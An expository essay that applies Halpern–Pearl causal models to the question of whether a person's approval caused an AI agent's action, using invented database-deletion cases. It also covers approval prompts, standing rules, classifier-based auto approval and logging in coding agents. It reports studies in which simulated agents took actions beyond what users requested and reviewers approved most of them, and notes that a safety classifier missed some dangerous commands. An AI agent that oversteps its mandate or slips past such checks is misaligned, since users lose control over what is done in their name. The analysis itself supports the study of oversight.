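# Did the Human's Approval Cause the AI's Action? How the Answer Depends on the Causal Model

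## Approving an AI agent's action, and modelling one approval

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling other services or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this working definition but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers commonly add a step where a person approves an action before the agent carries it out.

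Suppose the person approves and the action goes ahead. Someone may then claim that the person controlled what the agent did, because the approval caused it. This is a *control claim*. In simple cases it is close to a plain matter of fact, but its causal part is hard to settle when the action has more than one permission behind it. Philosophers and computer scientists who study *actual causation* ask which particular event brought about a particular outcome on one occasion. They test such causal claims with *causal models*, which are small systems of variables and equations, and the answer can depend on which model they use.

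### How people approve what agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a typical approval step. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Manual mode the software stops before certain actions and displays a prompt. If the agent tries to run a project's tests, for instance, the user sees the exact command and can answer yes, no, "Yes, and don't ask again", or, on some prompts, yes with a switch to automatic approval.

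When a user chooses "Don't ask again" for a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), Claude Code saves a permanent rule in a settings file. The rule covers matching commands in all later sessions on the same body of code, so one click can authorise an action a month later that nobody reviews. People can also write the rules themselves. An allow rule lets an action run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

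Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. In an account of how its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) says that users can approve an action once or for a whole session, and that rules let everyday harmless commands run without asking the user. An optional reviewer, also an AI agent, receives the planned action with some recent context and can approve it in the user's place.

Automatic approval of this kind has spread quickly. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, a person still had to approve every file change and shell command by default. By August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had decided that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in a mode where a classifier model judges whether each action is acceptable or risky. The product returns to manual approval only after three blocked actions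 in a row or twenty in a session. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, they reject 39% of them. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its experiment is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so it missed 11%, as the software developer Simon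 Willison pointed out.

These are a company's own numbers, published to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Still, an independent study found a similar pattern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" rather than a fixed answer for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 overreaching actions ran, 133 because the system asked and a participant approved, and 15 automatically under an "allow" rule.

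So a recorded click may precede an action that the user never wanted. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They draw a similar lesson for designers, that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference and that what an agent has permission to do can differ from what the user meant it to do.

### From approval to control

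In the ordinary case, there is still a solid mechanical basis for inferring control from approval. The software holds the action back until the person answers, and a "no" stops it, so the action would not have run if the person had not clicked "yes". The click is also the last human act before the action, and unlike attention or understanding, it can leave a record. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that if an organisation switches on Codex's logging, the log includes an entry for each decision about a tool, showing whether the answer was "approved" or "denied" and whether it came from the user or the configuration.

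Operators use records like these to audit what their agents did and to meet compliance requirements, and investigators use them too. When a security alert flags unusual behaviour by Codex inside OpenAI, an AI triage system reads the original request, the approval decisions and the results. It passes its analysis to the security team, which must distinguish real incidents from expected behaviour and harmless mistakes. A court hearing a dispute over a damaging action would also have reason to look at the approval, because lawyers commonly test causation in tort, the law of civil wrongs, by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, call this perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort law.

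A log entry with the source "user" records which route the permission came through, but the entry alone does not show what would have happened if the user had kept silent.

The approval rates don't answer it either. They describe what reviewers tend to do, or how well prompts work as a safeguard in general, whereas a control claim concerns one approval and one action. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock lists the distinguishing features of actual causation in *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021). Actual causation relates particular events, such as one throw of a stone and one broken window, and implies nothing about stones and windows in general. It depends on what actually happened. People usually judge it afterwards, when it is often easier to establish than it would have been to predict. It also bears on moral responsibility and legal liability in a way that general tendencies do not.

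How reliably a reviewer catches dangerous commands doesn't determine whether one of their approvals caused a particular action. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it may have caused a deletion, because nothing else would have triggered it on that occasion. A careful reviewer who catches nearly every dangerous command may give an approval that makes no difference because the action was going to run anyway. Statistics about approval fatigue are good evidence on whether approval prompts protect people, but they don't establish what caused the deletion of a given database.

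### Causal models

To answer a question about one occasion, we need to work out what would have happened otherwise. Causal models, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, give us a way to do this. Halpern and Hitchcock introduce them with the example of a forest fire, in which lightning may strike, an arsonist may drop a lit match, and the forest may burn.

The modeller first chooses *variables* for the things that can vary, and gives each a *range*, the list of values it may take. Here L is 1 if lightning strikes, ML is 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and F is 1 if there is a fire. Each is 0 otherwise. A range can have more than two values, as in a model of a stuck door that might need three, for no push, a normal push and a hard shove.

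The *equations* then specify how each variable responds to the others. If either lightning or the match is enough for a fire, the equation is F = max(L, ML), so F is 1 if at least one of the two is 1. If the fire needs both, the equation is F = min(L, ML). The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. So if the forest starts burning for some third reason, it does not follow that lightning struck.

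Variables whose values are determined by the equations are *endogenous*. The rest are *exogenous*, meaning the modeller takes their values as given. In the forest model, an exogenous variable stands for whatever caused the lightning and whatever led the arsonist to act, and its value determines L and ML. A *context* is a full assignment of values to the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, a context determines the value of every other variable. Only values of endogenous variables can count as causes, so L and ML need to be endogenous even though nothing in the model explains the lightning or the arson.

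The last ingredient is *intervention*. To find out what would have happened without the match, the modeller replaces the equation for ML with ML = 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and solves again. The statement "if ML were set to 0, F would be 1" is written [ML ← 0](F = 1). It is true in a context where lightning also strikes and either the match or the lightning is enough to start the fire.

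Setting a variable differs from observing it. A low barometer reading is evidence of low air pressure, but pushing the needle up does not raise the pressure. Setting a variable, called an intervention, changes only that variable and its effects. In Hitchcock's example, Suzy throws a stone at a window and something knocks it out of the air. The window stays whole, but Suzy has still thrown the stone. For the same reason, setting an approval to "not given" does not change the agent's earlier request.

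### One approval at 14:03

This invented case has the same structure as the forest fire where either cause is enough. An agent asks to delete a database. A reviewer approves the request at 14:03, and the deletion runs. Without that approval, the deletion would still have run at 14:05 under the organisation's standing rule, unless someone had rejected it first.

With the two-minute timer, the click and the rule can both apply to the same action. Current products tend to keep them separate. In Claude Code, an allow rule that applies removes the prompt, so the reviewer would have nothing to click. In Codex, the action does not go ahead if the automatic reviewer runs out of time, whereas the invented rule lets it proceed.

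Three variables are enough for a first model:

- H is 1 if the reviewer approves and 0 if the reviewer gives no answer.
- R is 1 if the standing rule covers the action and 0 if it doesn't.
- E is 1 if the deletion runs and 0 if it doesn't.

The equation is E = H or R, meaning that E is 1 if at least one of H and R is 1. The *plain model* has this equation and no variables besides E, H and R. The exogenous part is whatever led the reviewer to approve and the organisation to adopt the rule. One can write each context as a pair (H, R), and the actual context is (1, 1).

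| H: reviewer approves | R: rule covers the action | E: deletion runs | The story behind the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | What happened: approval at 14:03, with the rule in reserve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | An ordinary prompt, which the reviewer approves |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No answer, so the rule runs the deletion at 14:05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No answer and no rule, so the database stays |

In the second row, [H ← 0](E = 0) holds, meaning that there is no deletion without the approval, so inferring control from approval looks safe. In the first row, the formula is false, because setting H to 0 leaves R at 1 and the deletion still runs. Setting only R to 0 doesn't prevent the deletion either. The database is kept only when both are 0. Whether the approval can still count as a cause in the first row depends on a more exact definition of "cause" than the but-for test.

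H = 0 means that the reviewer stayed silent, not that they rejected the deletion. A rejection would also have stopped the deletion under the rule, but H has no value for it, so the model cannot represent what would have happened if the reviewer had said no.

An engineer could test part of this model by building a copy of the system, leaving the request unanswered and waiting until 14:05. If nothing ran, the equation would be wrong. More generally, Halpern and Hitchcock point out that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations among them are correct. The equations give objective information about the results of interventions.

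They argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective and that no set is uniquely right. In their example of a traffic accident, an engineer blames the design of the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub by the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and each reflects a different choice of variables. They conclude that judgments of actual causation are also partly subjective, even among people who agree on all the equations.

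They don't conclude that every selection is acceptable. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused a crash must be able to justify the model behind the argument, and the other side needs to know which objections to it are fair. In the database case, an objection would probably be aimed at the first row of the table, where the approval and the rule are both in place and the deletion runs. The plain model has no separate variable for whether the click or the timer triggered the deletion. The reviewer's lawyer and the database owner's lawyer could accept every 0 and 1 in the table and still disagree about whether the model needs such a variable.

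## Testing whether the approval was a cause

In the database case, the approval and the standing rule each fail the but-for test. If but-for causes were the only causes, neither would have caused the deletion. That is hard to accept, because the model contains no other possible cause.

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of causation for cases like this. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) describes those of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl as the most influential by far. They first published a definition in 2001 and tightened it in 2005. Halpern then revised it alone in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) and called the result the *modified definition*.

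### The modified definition

A candidate cause has the form X = x, where X may stand for one variable or several. The outcome is φ, which in the approval cases is E = 1. The sign ⊨ means that a statement is true in a given model M and context u, and ¬φ means that φ is false. X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2(a^m): There is a set W of endogenous variables, whose actual values are w, and a setting x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
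- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller set taken from X satisfies AC1 and AC2(a^m).

AC1 requires that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened. AC2(a^m) requires that some change to the candidate would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with certain other variables held at their actual values. AC3 requires that the candidate include nothing unnecessary. Without it, as Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

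The *witness* is the alternative setting in which the outcome would have been different. It consists of the frozen variables, their values and the changed value of the candidate. A *but-for cause* is a single event that passes the test with no variables frozen. When the smallest set that passes contains several events, the whole set is the cause and each event in it is *part of a cause*.

A but-for cause is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, so they can disagree only when the but-for test fails.

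### Running the test on approvals

The first example is an invented system in which the approval alone determines whether the action runs, so E = H. The reviewer approves, and the action runs. If we set H to 0 and hold no other variables fixed, E becomes 0, so the approval is a but-for cause.

Next, suppose the action needs both a proposal from the agent (P = 1) and an approval (H = 1), so E = P and H. This has the same structure as the forest fire that needs both lightning and a match. Setting either P or H to 0 stops the action, so each is a cause. The two together are not a further cause, because AC3 rules out a set when one of its members qualifies as a cause alone.

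The approval is still a but-for cause here even if the reviewer thoughtlessly approves whatever the agent proposes, so that H = P. Setting H to 0 overrides that habit and leaves P at 1, and the action doesn't run.

Freezing a variable matters when there is a backup reviewer. Suppose a second reviewer steps in only when the first gives no answer, and then always approves. Let K = 1 if the second reviewer approves, so K = not H and E = H or K. The first reviewer approved, so K = 0. If we set H to 0, the second reviewer approves and the action still runs, so the first approval isn't a but-for cause. But the definition permits freezing K at its actual value of 0, and then setting H to 0 gives E = 0. The first approval is therefore a cause.

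Freezing variables at their actual values doesn't help in the plain model, where E = H or R. Apart from the outcome E, the only other variable to freeze is R, and freezing it at its actual value of 1 guarantees that the deletion runs. So H = 1 fails the test on its own, and R = 1 fails in the same way. Setting both to 0 does stop the deletion, and since neither passes alone, the pair is minimal. The cause is "H = 1 and R = 1", and the approval is part of it. Halpern reaches the same conclusion about the lightning and the match when either is enough to start the fire.

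The next case, the deferring reviewer, has a different causal structure. An agent gives each action a risk score, and S = 1 means that the score is good enough for the action to run with no human involved. A reviewer sees the score and approves exactly when S = 1. The equations are H = S and E = S or H, and all three variables equal 1.

Setting the score S to 0 makes the approval H equal 0 as well, so the action does not run (E = 0), and the score is a but-for cause. Setting only H to 0 leaves S at 1, and the action still runs. Holding S fixed at 1 does not change this result. Setting both to 0 stops the action, but setting S to 0 is enough by itself, so AC3, the minimality condition, excludes the pair. No minimal set contains the approval, so it is not even part of a cause.

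The verdict changes if the modeller assumes the reviewer decides independently, so that the context sets H directly. Setting S to 0 then leaves H at 1, so the score alone fails the test. The smallest set that passes is again the pair of score and approval, which makes the approval part of a cause. This model has the same form as the plain model, with S in place of R.

S, H and E all equal 1 in both versions, so a log would contain the same entries. The versions differ in what the reviewer would have done with a bad score. A reviewer who would have approved anyway, such as a tired user who clicks "yes" to whatever appears, is part of a cause, but one who takes the score seriously and would have held back is not. This result is awkward for anyone who wants causal verdicts to reflect good oversight.

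It also matters where the reviewer's information comes from. Suppose the reviewer reads the command without seeing the score, and both the score and the reviewer respond correctly to whether the command is harmless (G = 1). Then S = G, H = G and E = S or H. Halpern discusses an example with this form, one source with two copies, and notes that the source is a but-for cause. Under AC2(a^m) and AC3, S = 1 and H = 1 together are another cause, because changing either copy alone leaves the other at 1, while changing both stops the action. So the approval is part of a cause if the reviewer reads the command, but not if the reviewer reads the score, even when the two reviewers would approve the same commands.

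### The 2001 and 2005 definitions

The modified definition lets the modeller freeze variables only at their actual values. Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*, had also allowed values the variables never had, because they thought some genuine causes could be found only in this way. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone would have burned down the whole forest. To show that one match was a cause, they considered what would have happened if the other arsonist had not dropped his.

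Such freedom needs a check, so their AC2 has two clauses. The modeller divides the endogenous variables into a group Z, which contains X, and a group W:

- AC2(a): for some settings x′ and w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z gives the actual values.

The first clause is the but-for test in a situation that may never have existed. Under the second, the outcome must still occur in that situation when the candidate cause keeps its actual value, even if some variables in Z are put back to theirs. In the journal version of *Causes and Explanations* (2005), the aim is to allow only contingencies that don't interfere with active causal processes. To that end Halpern and Pearl strengthened the second clause:

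- AC2(b^u): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The outcome must now also occur when only some of the changes to W have been made.

In the plain model, we can take W to be R and set it to 0. The deletion then runs only if the human approves. Putting R back to 1, as the 2005 clause requires, leaves the deletion running. H = 1 and R = 1 are therefore each a complete cause under both older definitions.

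For the deferring reviewer, we set S to 0. The action then doesn't run if H = 0, but if H = 1 it runs whether S stays at 0 or returns to 1. The approval passes the test again, although under the modified definition it was not even part of a cause.

| Arrangement | Equations | The approval in 2001 and 2005 | The approval in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only gate | E = H | Cause | Cause |
| Proposal and approval both required | E = P and H | Cause | Cause |
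| Plain model | E = H or R | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Deferring reviewer | H = S, E = S or H | Cause | Neither |
| Independent reviewer | E = S or H | Cause | Part of a cause |

The disagreement over the plain model is partly about words. In his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, as Beckers reports, Halpern suggests treating "part of a cause" as what people ordinarily mean by "cause". On that reading, all three definitions agree about the plain model but still disagree about the deferring reviewer. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones, so the modified definition can differ from either of them only by excluding something the older one counts as a cause.

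The two older definitions can also give different answers. In the standard example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. Similarly, suppose an action runs if a first reviewer approves and a second countersigns, or if an administrator uses an override. With N for the countersignature and V for the override, E = (H and N) or V. The first reviewer approves, the second doesn't countersign, and the administrator overrides. Intuitively, the first approval didn't cause the action, but it counts as a cause under the 2001 definition, which lets us imagine the countersignature present and the override absent. The 2005 clause rules this out because if only the override is removed, N stays at 0 and the action doesn't run, whether or not the first reviewer approves. The modified definition doesn't allow the imagined situation at all.

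The 2005 repair also had drawbacks. Under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event. The same was claimed for the 2005 version, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) showed that this was false.

### Why Halpern changed the definition

Halpern starts from a familiar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. To explain why Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point out that her rock hit it and his did not. Because we appeal to what happened, Halpern thinks a test should hold other variables only at values they actually had.

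This makes the definition much simpler. If the modeller leaves the candidate cause alone and freezes other variables at their actual values, nothing has changed from the actual situation, so the outcome still occurs. The second clause of the older definitions therefore always holds, so Halpern can drop it.

He also argues from cases, including one from Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the older definitions, the two votes for B are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if there is a third candidate who receives no votes. This is because, if eight of A's voters had chosen the third candidate, making the count 9 to 2 to 8, one of B's voters could have produced a tie by switching to the third candidate. The modified definition doesn't allow this imagined count, so the votes for B are not causes.

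The modified definition is a less clear improvement in another case. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Under the older definitions, the antidote is a cause of the survival, which strikes most people as wrong. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

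The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so this has the same form as the plain model. An approval with a standing rule behind it therefore gets the same verdict as an antidote to a poison that nobody used. Halpern finds the verdict on the antidote not so unreasonable, but adds that taking normality into account can remove it.

His last reason is that the modified definition makes a proposed witness easier to check, because it only requires solving the equations once. The older definitions also require checking the outcome for all the relevant subsets of variables. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition and Σ₂ᵖ-complete under the 2001 definition, and most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder. The difference hardly matters with three variables, but it could in a model of a large agent system.

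None of this proves that the modified definition is correct. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and he aims only to show that his is useful.

### The obedient gang

In a review of *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour (2018) criticize the modified definition using a case with the same structure as the deferring reviewer. A variable X sets Y, and either X or Y is enough for Z. They say that this structure has no name and seems to have been overlooked in the literature. Under the modified definition, X = 1 is a cause of Z = 1, but Y = 1 is not even part of a cause. Halpern told them in a personal communication that he endorses this result.

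They do not object to it for machines. If X is a component stuck at 1 that forces Y and Z to 1 when Z should be 0, the repair is to replace X, and an engineer looking for the root cause would agree.

Rosenberg and Glymour then tell a different story with the same equations. A gang leader orders his followers to join him in a murder, and they obey. He and his followers all shoot at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Under the modified definition, the leader alone caused the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable" and say we should reject any theory that implies it unless someone can supply a plausible general principle that separates responsibility from causation.

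An organisation can blame a reviewer for failing to check a command even if the check would have changed nothing. Someone who has shot a man is in a different position, and it sounds like a poor defence to say that he would not have fired without the order.

Perhaps a better reply is that the model is too crude. The leader both gives an order and fires. If these are separate variables, the case becomes one source with two copies. The leader's shot and a follower's shot then form a minimal set, so the follower is part of a cause. This preserves the verdict about the gang, but it doesn't obviously help with the reviewer, because a risk score that triggers an action directly and also influences the reviewer may be just one thing.

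Making obedience uncertain doesn't help either. Halpern splits a probabilistic model into deterministic cases and calculates the probability that the causal claim is true across them. Suppose a follower obeys with probability p and never acts without an order. If he obeys, his shot is not a cause, for the reason already given, and if he disobeys, there is no shot. So, as Rosenberg and Glymour observe, the probability that he was a cause is zero for any value of p.

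A reviewer may not fit that pattern, because people sometimes approve things they should have stopped. Suppose that in a fraction q of the cases where a reviewer approves an action with a good score, the reviewer would also have approved it with a bad one. The approval is part of a cause only in those cases, so the probability that it is part of a cause is q. This probability depends on the reviewer's willingness to approve actions with bad scores, not on how often the reviewer approves actions with good ones.

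### Sufficiency as well as necessity

Beckers traces the trouble to the neglect of a common intuition, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means the cause belongs to a group of conditions that together guarantee the effect but would not guarantee it without the cause. Pearl began with this intuition, but Beckers thinks Pearl and Halpern soon abandoned it and revised their definitions to fit examples. That method is unlikely to produce agreement because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them differ.

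Beckers's reconstruction begins with three possible senses of "sufficient". In the weakest sense, X = x is sufficient for the outcome if the outcome occurs when the modeller sets X to x and leaves everything else alone. In the strongest sense, the outcome must occur whatever values the other variables take. *Strong sufficiency* falls between these two and requires that X = x determine the values of a chain of variables leading to the outcome, whatever values the variables off the chain take.

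He proves that the modified definition is equivalent to a necessary-element test that uses the weakest reading, applied in the actual context. The modified definition is the only one of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions that fits the intuition at all. But setting variables to the values they already have must reproduce the actual outcome, so the sufficiency half of the test is always met and the necessity half decides every case.

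Beckers prefers strong sufficiency. Under this test, X = x is a cause if, together with other actual facts, it is strongly sufficient for the outcome, and some other value of X in its place would not be. For the deferring reviewer, H = 1 guarantees E = 1 whatever S is, and H = 0 doesn't, so the approval is a cause. The obedient follower's shot is a cause by the same test. The approval is a cause in every row of the table.

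As further evidence against the modified definition, he gives a family of cases that use the override example's equation, E = (H and N) or V. In every row, the first reviewer has approved and the administrator has overridden. The rows differ in whether the second reviewer countersigned and in how the countersignature and the override are connected. "Yes" means that the first approval is a cause or part of one.

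| Countersigned? | Connection | 2005 | 2015 | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Second reviewer copies the administrator (N = V) | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Administrator copies the second reviewer (V = N) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | None | No | No | No |
| No | Second reviewer countersigns only without an override (N = not V) | Yes | No | No |
| No | Administrator overrides only without a countersignature (V = not N) | Yes | Yes | No |

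The strangest case is the last row, where the first approval had no effect because nobody countersigned it. If the second reviewer had countersigned, the administrator would have stayed out, and the action would not have run without the first approval. Removing the approval or adding the countersignature would not have stopped the action on its own, so under the modified definition the cause is the approval together with the missing countersignature.

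Beckers finds it unacceptable to call the first approval a cause whenever the countersignature is missing, and he also thinks the answer should not change with the connections. He allows that someone might find a consistent rationale for the changes. One possible rationale is that the connections are real facts about the organisation, so a counterfactual theory's answer ought to depend on them. This defends the second and third rows reasonably well but does little to defend the last.

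Voting panels raise a similar problem. Beckers borrows an example about five ranchers, which can be retold with five reviewers. If the first two agree, their answer stands. If the last four agree and the first dissents, the first reviewer's answer stands. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to run an action, the other three vote against, and it runs. Under the modified definition, each vote against is part of a cause of the action running. For example, reversing the second and third votes together would have left a majority of three to two against the action, but reversing either alone would not have stopped it. Halpern agrees that only the first two votes should count as causes, and he gets that answer by adding variables for the voting mechanism.

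Beckers claims that his definition gives the right answer without the extra variables, but this seems mistaken. The first reviewer's yes and the three noes guarantee that the action runs, whatever the second reviewer does. Changing any one of the noes to a yes removes that guarantee, so each no is a cause by his test too.

His definition has a more serious drawback for control claims, as one of his own examples shows. In an adapted version, a system always runs a requested action. The action goes through the main queue if the reviewer approves, and otherwise through one of two backup queues, depending on the load. Withholding approval would not prevent the action under any setting of the other variables, so the approval is not a cause under any of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions.

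Under Beckers's definition, the approval is a cause, because the request and the approval together determine which queue the action takes, while the request alone leaves two possibilities open. If one of the backup queues is removed, the approval is no longer a cause under the same definition. Beckers considers both answers to his example plausible. But the modified definition gives the better answer here, because a person who could never have stopped an action by refusing did not control it by approving.

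## Choosing the variables

In the database case, whether the approval counts as a cause can depend on whether the model includes a variable for what triggered the deletion. In the standard illustration, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers shatters it a moment before his would have.

The obvious model has ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters, with BS = ST or BT. Apart from the labels, this is the plain model. Each throw is part of a cause, and nothing in the equation favours Suzy. So Halpern adds two variables that he and Pearl had used before. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact:

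- SH = ST
- BH = BT and (not SH)
- BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1 and BH = 0. If we hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle stays intact, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw is no longer even part of a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does.

The witness for Suzy is a strange situation in which she doesn't throw, Billy throws accurately, and his rock still doesn't hit the intact bottle. The equation for BH predicts a hit, but the modeller overrides it to keep the actual fact that Billy's rock didn't hit.

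Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, treats the antidote in the unpoisoned coffee the same way. Without an extra variable, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, which most people find wrong. Halpern adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, and the victim survives if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralises it. Since there was no poison to neutralise, the absence of poison is now the cause and the antidote no longer is.

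### Four models of one deletion

The same kind of addition changes the verdict on the 14:03 approval. Let A mean that the approval alone triggered the deletion, B that the rule alone triggered it, and C that the two triggered it together. In all four models below, H and R equal 1, and E is 1 whenever H or R is 1.

| Model | Added variables | Equation for E | Approval | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
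| Plain | None | E = H or R | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Approval-first | B = (not H) and R | E = H or B | Cause | Neither |
| Rule-first | A = H and (not R) | E = R or A | Neither | Cause |
| Full-mechanism | A and B as above, C = H and R | E = A or B or C | Cause | Cause |

The witnesses are short enough to check by hand:

- **Plain:** set H and R to 0 together and freeze nothing. Neither change is enough alone.
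- **Approval-first:** hold B at 0 and set H to 0. Nothing triggers the deletion, so E = 0. Changing R achieves nothing while H = 1.
- **Rule-first:** hold A at 0 and set R to 0. Here changing H achieves nothing while R = 1.
- **Full-mechanism:** for the approval, hold B at 0 and set H to 0, which also makes C equal 0. For the rule, hold A at 0 and set R to 0.

These models relabel Example 3.6 in Halpern's 2015 paper, with the approval replacing the lightning and the rule replacing the dropped match. The rule-first model is the mirror image of one he gives.

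Halpern calls this behaviour a feature of his definition. He argues that including A, B and C suggests the modeller cares how the fire came about. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned, but by a different mechanism, so the lightning is part of the reason the fire happened the way it did. In the plain model, we essentially don't care about the details. If we care only about whether the lightning was a cause, he says, we would add B alone.

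That last step is awkward in a dispute, because people who ask different questions will each choose a model that answers "yes". Someone who asks whether the approval was a cause adds B and finds that it was, while someone who asks about the rule adds A and finds that the rule was the cause and the approval was not. Halpern's defence explains why a person with a settled interest might use one of these models, but the lawyers have opposite interests, so they need something outside the model to choose between A and B.

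### What could make one model right

In the database case, the deletion ran at 14:03 and not at 14:05, which is a fact like whose rock hit the bottle. We can read B as "the deletion runs at 14:05", which an engineer could check in a log. The approval-first model therefore describes this case's mechanism better than the plain model does, and the approval is a cause.

Without a two-minute gap, the deciding fact may be how the software is written. Suppose a dispatcher, a small program that starts permitted actions, runs an action if the condition "approved or covered" is true. In many programming languages, the computer evaluates such a condition from left to right and stops at the first part that is true, so if an approval is on file, the dispatcher never reads the rule. If the condition were "covered or approved" and a rule were in place, the dispatcher would never read the approval. The two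 programs give the same result for every combination of H and R, but they follow different branches when both permissions are present.

An engineer can expose the difference by making the rule file unreadable, so that any attempt to open it crashes the program. The "approved or covered" dispatcher still runs an approved action, while the other one crashes before checking for approval. In the first program, B stands for a real step that the engineer can disable, the rule check that follows a failed approval check. In the second program, A stands for the corresponding step, the approval check that follows a failed rule check.

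A third dispatcher might read both permissions before deciding. If it has separate code for "approval only", "rule only" and "both", the full-mechanism model fits it, and each permission is a cause. If it just counts the permissions and runs the action when the count is at least one, each is only part of a cause. Removing one permission doesn't stop the action: if we hold the count at its actual value of 2, the action still runs, and if we let the count change, it falls to 1, which is still enough. Halpern reaches the same conclusion for two voters and a machine that adds up their votes.

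So a programmer who swapped two words in the code could stop the approval from counting as a cause, without changing what the system does or what the reviewer knows. Such a detail seems a poor basis for saying that a person controlled an action, though it may be a good one for saying what triggered it, just as a tenth of a second between two rocks is enough to settle who broke a bottle.

Halpern discusses another case where one equation fits two stories, an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Relabelled for approvals, it has a switch T that is 0 in manual mode and 1 in automatic mode. In manual mode an action runs if a person has approved it, and in automatic mode it runs if a rule covers it:

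E = ((not T) and H) or (T and R)

Suppose all three variables are 1. Under the modified definition, the approval is part of a cause, even though it seems irrelevant when the agent is in automatic mode. This is because setting T and H to 0 together stops the action, and neither change is enough alone. Adding one variable for "ran by the manual route" and another for "ran by the automatic route" corrects this. We can then hold the manual-route variable at 0 and stop the action by changing T alone, so the approval is no longer part of a cause.

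Suppose the organisation has written its policy differently. A covered action runs if someone has approved it or automatic mode is on. An uncovered action runs only if someone has approved it and manual mode is on. This policy gives the same result as the original in all eight combinations of T, H and R, so nobody could tell the two apart by trying out those settings. But if we add one variable for each of the new policy's two clauses, the approval stays part of a cause, because the first clause treats the approval and automatic mode as alternatives.

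According to Halpern, the difference is meaningful only if we can intervene on the added variables. He calls them "structuring" variables and accepts that some don't correspond to a separate physical part. But a modeller who includes one must accept that it could be set independently, as when a faulty connection keeps a lamp off even though the switch is in the right position.

### Refining a model without changing the old relations

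The modeller's freedom to add to a model must have some limit. Halpern's example of cheating starts from the richer model of the rocks and adds a new path by which Billy's throw shatters the bottle without his rock hitting it. Billy's throw then counts as a cause only because the added path has changed the story.

To exclude this, Halpern defines a *conservative extension*. The larger model M′ must have the same exogenous variables as M and must keep all of M's endogenous variables, the set V. In addition, for every context u, every old variable X and every setting w of the other old variables W = V − {X}:

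(M, u) ⊨ [W ← w](X = x) if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [W ← w](X = x)

Halpern compares this to looking through a better magnifying glass. We may discover variables that we couldn't see before, but setting the old ones must still have the same results. He proves that, under this condition, every causal statement that mentions only old variables has the same truth value in both models.

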